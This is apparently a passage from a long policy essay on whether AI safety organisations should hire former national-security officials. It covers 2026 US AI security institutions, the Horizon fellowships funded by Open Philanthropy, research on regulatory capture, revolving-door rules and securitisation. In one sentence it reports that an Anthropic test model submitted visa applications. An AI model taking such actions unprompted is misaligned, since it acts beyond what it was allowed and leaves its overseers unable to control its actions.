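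That is true of most of the group, but their expertise is mostly in China, intelligence and defence technology. Carney is the only fellow whose published biography centres on negotiating rules between departments. None of the 14 biographies mentions a job in Congress, although FSI plans to brief congressional staff, so Harris has to fill that gap himself. Technical experience is even scarcer among FSI's leaders, since CAIS's announcement mentions no work at an AI company for any of them. However, CAIS's new president, Devin Kim, led work on training tools at xAI.

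### Where the government decides about frontier AI

Security agencies took on a much larger role in American AI policy during 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency run classified tests and design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role.

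Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the reason, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they went. A nonprofit whose contacts were all in Congress would have had little to offer in those 18 days. On 22 June, five allied governments warned that models capable of serious hacking would be widely available within months. An intelligence veteran, in The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, interprets the June order as the first step in a national security framework for AI.

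In October, Trump set up the task force under Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he prefers for AI. Clayton's vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Cybernews article *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

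The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, so its 120 days end on about 12 February 2027. In the week of the meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or weak corrective action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) to the government. The force also commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but it discussed no new laws or rules.

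On 12 November the members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December they met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group and will recommend enforcement priorities, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

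Much of the work on frontier AI now happens in security institutions, but they have made few binding decisions. The June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, and the companies could miss the accord's deadlines without breaking any law. The clearest exception is the takedown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The people who run these institutions are often not security professionals either. Clayton spent more than two decades at a Wall Street law firm, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his office handled terrorism and espionage cases. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he became intelligence chief on 3 August 2026, two months before Trump gave him the AI job. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) adds that he has no background in the technology industry.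 Michael is a former Uber executive, and Kupor is a former venture capitalist.

Another venture capitalist, David Sacks, may have had more effect on the June order than any official, though he had already left his post as Trump's AI "czar". Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

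Supporters of hiring insiders can answer that even after Sacks intervened, somebody had to write the thresholds and run the tests, and the order gave much of that work to the NSA. This is a good answer for a nonprofit that wants to influence tests, thresholds or incident reports, but it applies mainly to the United States. A Pentagon career is of little use with the European Commission's AI Office, which is a civilian body.

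Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to bring frontier AI under their control because the security risks are real, but fears that it will end up in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. An AI safety organisation that recruits from those agencies could make that more likely by making them seem the natural place to set AI policy. Leicht proposes looking for security measures that spread power as well as concentrate it. Designing those would take people who know how the agencies work, so his worry bears more on what an insider argues for than on whether to hire one.

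### How hard it is to learn from outside

Anyone can look up how a bill becomes law, but according to 80,000 Hours, outsiders lack trust and a place in the conversations where people settle things informally. Politicians do not have time to master every subject, so they rely on a few people they already trust to help them form a view. The 80,000 Hours guide describes the institutional knowledge and network gained in a government job as "hard to build any other way".

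Secrecy makes AI governance harder. Hersman points out that the government's knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous capabilities is classified, while companies build the models. She argues for a centre where the two could share what they know. Former officials whose clearances have lapsed cannot read the latest intelligence, but they know which office holds it and what that office can release.

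Jeremie and Edouard Harris are a good counterexample, since they had no background in national security. The brothers, who trained as physicists, gave up their start-up to work on AI risk after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020. By March 2024 their company, Gladstone AI, had published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, credits them with building relationships with senior decision-makers in that time. But this took nearly four years of full-time work, and even then Congress never took up their boldest proposal, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model.

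Ike Harris, at FSI, unintentionally weakened the premise too when he argued on ChinaTalk that everyone who wants to work in policy should spend a year in Congress. If one year teaches so much, a nonprofit could send a young researcher on a congressional fellowship instead of hiring a veteran. She would know only one office, but that may be enough for a small organisation. The government is also creating its own route in for outsiders. A memorandum that Trump signed in June sets up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

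Outsiders can therefore gain procedural knowledge and trust, but this takes years. Hiring a former official avoids the wait, which matters most when a decision is weeks away, as it was for Anthropic in June.

### Old problems and new ones

Of the problems AI raises, theft looks most like an older security problem. In January 2026 a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes both cases. Counterintelligence officers have spent their careers dealing with employees who steal. They know how to limit what each person can see without stopping the work, and how to notice when someone copies files they have no reason to want.

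The government has knowledge about weapons that no company can buy. Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear experts to test whether its models could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). A company would struggle to run that test alone, because the people who know which details are dangerous hold security clearances and are not allowed to share those details with the company.

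The nuclear comparison fails on physical material, because a bomb-maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and well guarded. The industry group Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) notes that such barriers greatly reduce the risk from AI in the nuclear field, and that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack them. AI models are also much harder to keep from spreading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models on hacking tasks, and found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The institute cautions that open models may not match the newest jumps in ability as quickly. Even so, if the gap is a matter of months, protecting a model from theft only delays the spread of its abilities.

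Some AI incidents involve no spy, smuggler or other adversary. Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Someone who has spent 30 years studying adversaries has no obvious advantage in explaining why a model did that.

Former officials may also bring bad habits. Richard Danzig, Bill Clinton's navy secretary, said in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI; it needed "to get out of bed". He thinks the defence establishment is content to react, and that its rigid structure leads it to neglect fields such as cyber and AI. But Danzig is an insider too, and his criticism is useful because he can say which parts of the structure cause these problems.

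Defenders of the premise need only claim that methods carry over to AI, not that a model is like a warhead. These methods include working out what an inspector has to see before she can rule out cheating, and investigating a near miss without people hiding the facts. A former arms-control negotiator can tell engineers what a verification device must prove, but the engineers still have to build it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an AI agreement.

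### Whether both parties listen

An AI bill would need votes from both parties in the next Congress. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

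Some former officials work across party lines. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who served in the Pentagon under Barack Obama, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, he welcomed Trump's June memorandum as "an important step", even though the memorandum scrapped Joe Biden's directive on the same subject.

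Many insiders cannot work with both parties. 80,000 Hours warns that past ties to one party, even donations, can effectively limit a person to that party for many government jobs. Ike Harris worked for the Republican side of his committee, which probably helps him more with one party than with the other. The guide also warns that if people come to associate AI safety with one political camp, opponents can dismiss the whole field more easily.

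An organisation can avoid this problem by hiring from both parties, or by choosing career civil servants or military officers, whose jobs did not depend on a party. Either way, both parties listen to the staff as a whole, but seldom to any one adviser. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because members of Congress who already want to act have less need of former officials to persuade them. Wiblin finds AI less partisan in Congress than Trump's position would suggest, and names Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push to act.

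### Hiring to inform and hiring to sell

Anthropic took care to hire from both parties for its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced on 27 August 2025. Its 11 founding members include a former senator from each party, the heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump and Biden, and former advisers to the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the Senate. Judging by the posts they have held, the members have more seniority than FSI's whole staff.

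The council's purposes are different, however. Anthropic said the council would help it find and develop "high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. It said members would also deepen the company's partnerships with government and support standards for responsible use. In the same announcement, Anthropic mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, special models for national security customers, an offer of its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1, and its nuclear safety tests. A company with government customers can get safety and sales advice from the same people.

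One way to distinguish informing an agency from selling to it is to consider an agency that hears the advice and decides not to buy or use a system. An adviser whose job was to inform the agency may still have done it well, but one whose job was to win its business has failed. By this test, most of the council's stated work leans towards sales, though its work on standards leans towards informing. The council's members did not prevent a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

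FSI is closer to informing, but it starts with a preference for AI adoption, even though it has no model of its own to sell. Its stated aims include protecting frontier AI from theft and sabotage and helping the government "field AI systems with confidence". Harris said that the fellows could help the government seize the advantage AI gives it. FSI also offers third-party assessments of AI systems. If it advised a programme office not to use a system, that would be a good sign of its independence.

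### The arms-control precedent

The best historical support for hiring former officials comes from the Cold War. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how a group of American experts shaped nuclear arms control. He called them an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect and about the goals of policy.

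In the late 1950s strategists, economists and physicists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, worked out why two enemies might both gain by limiting their weapons. They wanted stability more than disarmament, so that neither side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. They also concluded, against common sense, that defences against missiles could make war more likely. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy, fearing this, would build more missiles to get through.

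John F. Kennedy's victory in 1960 brought several of these people into government, including Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who became the president's science adviser. American experts also explained the theory to Soviet scientists at private conferences, and officials later argued for it in formal talks. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile-defence sites. Adler argues that leaders depended on theory because nobody had ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides. Leaders facing the risk of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because none has ever happened. Even without the theory, Washington and Moscow might have limited their defences because the systems were expensive and worked poorly.

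The precedent fits FSI imperfectly. Adler's experts developed their ideas outside government and then brought them in, as Saif Khan and Jason Matheny did with chip controls. FSI mostly hires people who are leaving government. They know how to get an idea adopted, but they still need an idea to promote. Most of the arms controllers accepted a common theory, and AI policy has no equivalent. Fist and colleagues, for example, are unsure whether deliberately slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

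Verification was also easier in 1972. Governments owned all the missiles, and satellites could count launch sites and large radars. Frontier AI, by contrast, is built by private companies, and anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Gladstone's founders interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China will not sign an AI treaty as things stand. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that the technology to confidently check China's compliance does not yet exist, and that the Senate would also have to approve a treaty.

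The hardest difference to overcome may be in aims. The missile treaty depended on leaders in both capitals accepting that a lead in defences could make them less safe. But Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" when he explained his task force's purpose, in remarks carried by Khaleej Times.

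## The objection that insiders bring access and their funders' aims

An official who takes a former colleague's call is doing a favour to whoever pays that colleague. This access is one reason to hire former officials, and also the main complaint against the practice. Organisations with money can get a hearing that others cannot, and the public cannot easily see whose aims the adviser serves.

The complaint does not require anyone to be corrupt. Suppose a foundation believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and pays for 50 people who sincerely share that belief to work in government. Even if the foundation gave them no instructions and they never lied, Congress would hear more about catastrophe and less about, say, biased hiring software, because nobody paid for a similar group who worry about that.

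The main dispute of this kind in AI policy is about fellows entering government, who become insiders there, rather than officials leaving it.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the gravest risks to humanity.

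Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring AI developers to hold a government licence, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the industry's rules. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for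 full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The next month he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). He said that fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, and then they and the host offices choose each other. Horizon pays most fellows a base salary of $105,000 a year, for one or two years.

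Stretton's charge concerns both profit and policy, but the evidence for the concern about profit is thin. The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 was a grant, not an investment. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on the company's board, but Moskovitz promised to put any returns into his philanthropy.

It is also unclear whether the companies would have gained from licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could meet the terms of a licence, so the system would protect them from competitors. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers. Congress never passed a licensing law, so neither prediction has been tested. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed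 licensing that June, which counts against the theory that the fellows were advancing his company's interests.

The worry about policy is better founded. Open Philanthropy has long said it wants governments to take catastrophic risks seriously. In August 2022 it wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship left out the line about shared interests. Zwetsloot's reply is mostly about instructions, but a funder does not need to instruct people it selected because they already shared its concerns. Still, people who worry about catastrophe can disagree about what Congress should do, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments.

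Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in describing the influence as covert in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter. But few people would have noticed the chain of payments from Moskovitz to Open Philanthropy, to Horizon, to a staffer in a senator's office. A lobbyist for a civil rights group who met that staffer would have had little reason to look it up.

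### What the fellows changed

Nobody has publicly tied a Horizon fellow to a particular clause of a law. One senator's office told Politico that its fellow worked under senior aides, and another said its fellow had little to do with AI. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had mostly worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories. These offices had a reason to play down the fellows' role, and Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would help draft legislation.

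The dispute revived in 2025, this time over export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that August to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Congress left it out of that year's defence act.

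Horizon told the newspaper that host organisations decide what fellows work on. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split is a good answer to a charge of partisanship, but not to the charge that the funder cares about one set of risks, because members of either party can take up those concerns.

The financial tie also grew after 2022. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

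Critics who want to show that Open Philanthropy changed policy might do better to look at think tanks, since a year's salary for a junior aide buys very little compared with a research centre whose staff later run the policy. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, was one of three former CSET staff who worked on the 2022 chip controls at the White House. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. RAND, which Matheny now heads, faced the same questions over its part in the 2023 executive order on AI.

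### Company money and the fellowships of 2026

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups fund fellows in Congress. One is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. In December 2023, a second Politico report found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows AAAS had placed in the Senate. Stretton's description of an industry paying for congressional staff fits these six much better than Horizon's fellows, because the companies would have to obey any rules the Senate wrote.

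AAAS is an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon is between Open Philanthropy and its fellows. Anyone who accepts that arrangement as a safeguard for one programme should accept it for the other, unless the programmes differ in how they select fellows or in the terms of the gift.

These programmes have become a normal way into AI policy. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows full-time by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon was recruiting its 2027 group in summer 2026, again for federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, a similar programme, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices for 2026. They advise on subjects including AI and export controls, according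 to its announcement *Where They're Serving*.

Horizon now also supports people before they have a job in policy. Its part-time Career Accelerator, launched in April 2025, offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000 per person. Another advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, says Horizon had approved 15 grants and aimed to take 100 to 150 people a year. If selection matters more than instruction, as the 2022 document suggests, this programme deserves at least as much scrutiny as the fellowship.

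Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had remained in policy or public service. Founders Pledge treats this as a success, while the Washington Examiner treats the job offers fellows receive as a sign of lasting influence. Both can be right, because a former fellow who stays for years on a government salary no longer depends on the donor but probably holds many of the same views.

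### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Access alone is therefore not capture. Neither is a good rule that a company persuaded a regulator to adopt, or a bad rule that a regulator wrote without industry influence.

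Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five worked in research, six sessions were with American civil society groups, and four experts came from European or British organisations. The interviewer showed them 15 possible mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table below gives the six that came up most often. Its last column is an inference from the definitions, since Wei and colleagues did not sort the mechanisms this way.

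| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do | Does it need a former official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | No, but one would know when to start |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, testify, host dinners | No, but contacts make meetings easier to get |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers whose work suits them | No |
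| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models, or release only flattering ones | No |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | No, though a retired general has status too |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor coverage and host events with news outlets | No |

Only one of the 15 mechanisms, the revolving door, depends by definition on people moving between government and industry. Former officials could strengthen several others, particularly personal relationships. But AI companies that stopped hiring them could still fund professors, keep their training data secret and warn senators about losing to China.

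The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Two thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once binding rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. The best-known European case is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. In Washington, a top aide to Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed AI forums. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second place, but the company was also one of the largest investors in AI.

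One congressional interviewee described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. A staffer who refuses to listen to such people avoids the employer's points but also loses the useful information.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, much more than rules that shut out competitors, which was Raji's worry about licensing. Only three discussed that danger. But the sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience and excluded people then working for companies that develop general-purpose models. The study covers only corporate influence, so its definition of capture excludes influence by a foundation like Open Philanthropy. RAND employed the lead author as a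 fellow, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million the year before.

Newspaper evidence points the same way. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. They found the revolving door in ten, far fewer than contained disregard for existing laws or the framing of public debate. Six of the ten were among 25 articles taken from a collection the researchers had made of stories about regulation and capture. The other four were among 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. People who follow stories about capture will therefore read about the revolving door more often than ordinary news readers. The coding also took a lot of judgement, as the two people labelling each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

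### Who leaves government to lobby

By August, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified more than 100 former senior Biden staff at AI companies and related firms, including venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, argues that the companies are hiring people likely to hold power under a future Democratic president. In a related piece, it asks that such a president not give them senior posts, especially in AI policy or procurement. The count shows that the movement is substantial, but without a comparison with other industries or earlier administrations, it doesn't show that the movement is unusual.

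Bolton and McCrain (2023), in *A foot out the door*, provide better figures for an earlier period. They matched lobbying disclosures to personnel records for 15,750 civilian officials who served in the executive branch between 2000 and 2016, and checked the matches by hand. The officials were political appointees, White House staff or others in senior posts. Of the 9,620 who left government by 2015, 692 (about 7 per cent) became registered lobbyists.

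The rate varied widely around this average. Nearly 23 per cent of these officials at the Transportation Department became lobbyists, compared with 6 per cent at the Office of Management and Budget. With other characteristics held at their averages, the estimated chance of lobbying was 9.6 per cent for someone leaving the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council, and 3 per cent for someone leaving elsewhere. Senate-confirmed appointees had a 10 per cent chance. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, were if anything less likely than others to lobby, perhaps because many were near retirement.

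AI organisations like to hire from the groups with the highest registration rates, appointees and White House staff, though most people in those groups never registered. The study could not count people who advised companies without registering. It also left out congressional staff and the armed forces, so it would not include a retired general on an AI company's advisory council.

### What the safeguards cover

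Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific case they personally handled, such as a licence, contract or investigation. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving, and cabinet members face a broader two-year ban. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one year.

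These limits leave former officials a good deal of room. A general rule doesn't count as a specific case, so an official who drafted a chip control can later argue against it on behalf of a chip company, once any waiting period is over. Most of the limits also cover only contact with the government, so a former under secretary could spend her first month at a company explaining how to word a request to her old bureau, as long as someone else sent it without naming her as its source.

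The Pentagon's rules are tighter. Under a 2017 law, for one or two years after leaving, retired generals and admirals, and civilians of similar rank, may not take part in lobbying the Defense Department, even by preparing the case behind the scenes. Joe Biden's ethics pledge put a similar limit on his senior appointees, but on his first day back in office Donald Trump rescinded the order that created it. In the United Kingdom, ministers and the most senior civil servants normally accept a two-year ban on lobbying after they leave office, but the rules have no statutory force.

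Registered lobbyists who have held senior government posts must list those posts in their disclosures, which is how Bolton and McCrain could trace their careers. An adviser who stays below the registration threshold leaves no such record.

Money is harder to follow because American charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but can usually keep the names from the public. Private foundations must publish their grants, so reporters could find the gift from Good Ventures. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for wealthy people, has also given Horizon millions of dollars, and it does not have to disclose whose money that was.

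Recusal, staying out of a decision because of a personal interest, depends mainly on financial interests. A fellow on loan to an agency from a nonprofit could not help decide whether that nonprofit gets a grant, but he could still work on AI licensing even if the nonprofit's main donor has strong opinions about it. Stretton's proposal would close this gap in Congress, but an AI fellow could hardly work on AI if anyone with a policy interest in AI had paid for the post. The office would lose the expertise it wanted and rely more on lobbyists. Wei and colleagues more modestly suggest training government ethics officers in how the AI industry works. One of their interviewees said that these officers review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields.

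Longer waiting periods also have drawbacks. Crawford (2025), in *What ‘Revolving Door’ Laws Really Accomplish*, summarises a Boston University study of revolving-door laws in the American states, which found that legislators under these laws stayed in office longer and more often ran unopposed, and that fewer moderates stood for election. An earlier study by Marc Law and Cheryl Long looked at the state commissioners who regulate electricity and telephone companies. In states with such laws, fewer commissioners went on to work in the private sector, but commissioners had less expertise and served shorter terms. Neither study covers federal security officials, whose careers are quite different, but they suggest that a long ban would discourage some capable people from taking the job, a serious problem in a field where the government already struggles to hire.

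Zwetsloot and his critics agree on part of the remedy. He told Politico that offices should have their own permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. Wei and colleagues also recommend building expertise inside government and funding research from sources outside industry.

Until that happens, an organisation that employs insiders can publish more than the law requires. It could name who pays for each adviser, the adviser's other clients, and the subjects he stays out of. That would meet Skaggs's demand for disclosure but do little about Raji's complaint that civil rights groups had nothing like the money or coordination of Open Philanthropy's network.

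## Whether a national-security background distorts the view of AI

The public can learn from a disclosure form who pays an adviser, but not how his old job shaped his thinking. Critics make two complaints about how people from defence and intelligence approach AI. One is that they see it as a contest with foreign rivals, and so neglect public debate, cooperation with other countries, and civil harms such as biased hiring software. The other is that they know too little about the technology to judge it. Either fault could lead an honest adviser with no conflicts of interest to give bad advice.

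### How AI becomes a security issue

The complaint about rivals draws on the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. To securitise an issue, someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, in order to justify steps outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The attempt succeeds only if an audience, such as Congress or the public, accepts the claim. The theory concerns how people come to treat an issue as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. If a government regards the theft of an AI model as a threat to the nation's survival, rather than as an ordinary crime for the police, it may classify the research and vet everyone who works on it.

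Measures justified on security grounds can become excessive and escape legal and political control, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar argument about American AI policy. Reasonable people can disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat it as a question of survival, and few of them will vote for rules that seem to threaten that. Companies have learned to argue this way too, without needing a national-security insider to suggest it. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon replied that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

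*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. People who use a technology every day can check official warnings against their own experience, but nobody has used AGI, so claims about its dangers meet less resistance. Security agencies can also classify the evidence and decide who takes part in the work. This matters when hiring former officials, whose standing comes partly from secrets that listeners cannot check.

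The takedown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clear case of securitisation. The Commerce Department acted through an export-control directive three days after Fable 5's launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to frontier models from open politics to national security. But security professionals do not seem to have led it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Sacks, Wiles and Bessent made their careers in investment and political campaigns.

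*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. It distinguishes threat language, which names an enemy and demands urgent, exceptional measures, from risk language, which describes harms with many possible causes and calls for precautions, usually through ordinary regulation. The study labelled passages by theme. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.7 per cent of the labels were for militarisation and 3.3 per cent for regulation, compared with 1.6 and 20.3 per cent in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission, which later recommended controls on chip-making machines, mentioned China 696 times in its report.

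These figures fit the complaint about rivals, but they probably reflect the commission's job more than its members' careers. The commission had to study national security, but its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. RAND does defence work too, yet it had a part in the 2023 order, which used milder language.

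Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think some national-security measures don't hurt cooperation. A government that makes developers block help with biological weapons protects people in other countries too, even if it only means to protect its own citizens. If the United States guards its best models against Chinese theft, terrorists will also find them harder to get. Cooperation suffers when governments see each other as the danger. They may then build AI weapons, take fewer precautions for fear of falling behind, or in an extreme case attack a rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather governments managed AI through ordinary regulation and used security measures only as an exception.

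Governments also respond differently to the same fear. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China, and concludes that the urge to securitise AI is global but that local institutions determine the outcome. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* asks whether AI's military uses are so important that regulators should view the whole technology in terms of them. The EU's AI Act largely does not reflect that view, since it exempts military uses and deals mostly with civil harms.

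### What survived under the name of security

Defenders of security language reply that it kept government testing of AI going when a new president might have ended it.

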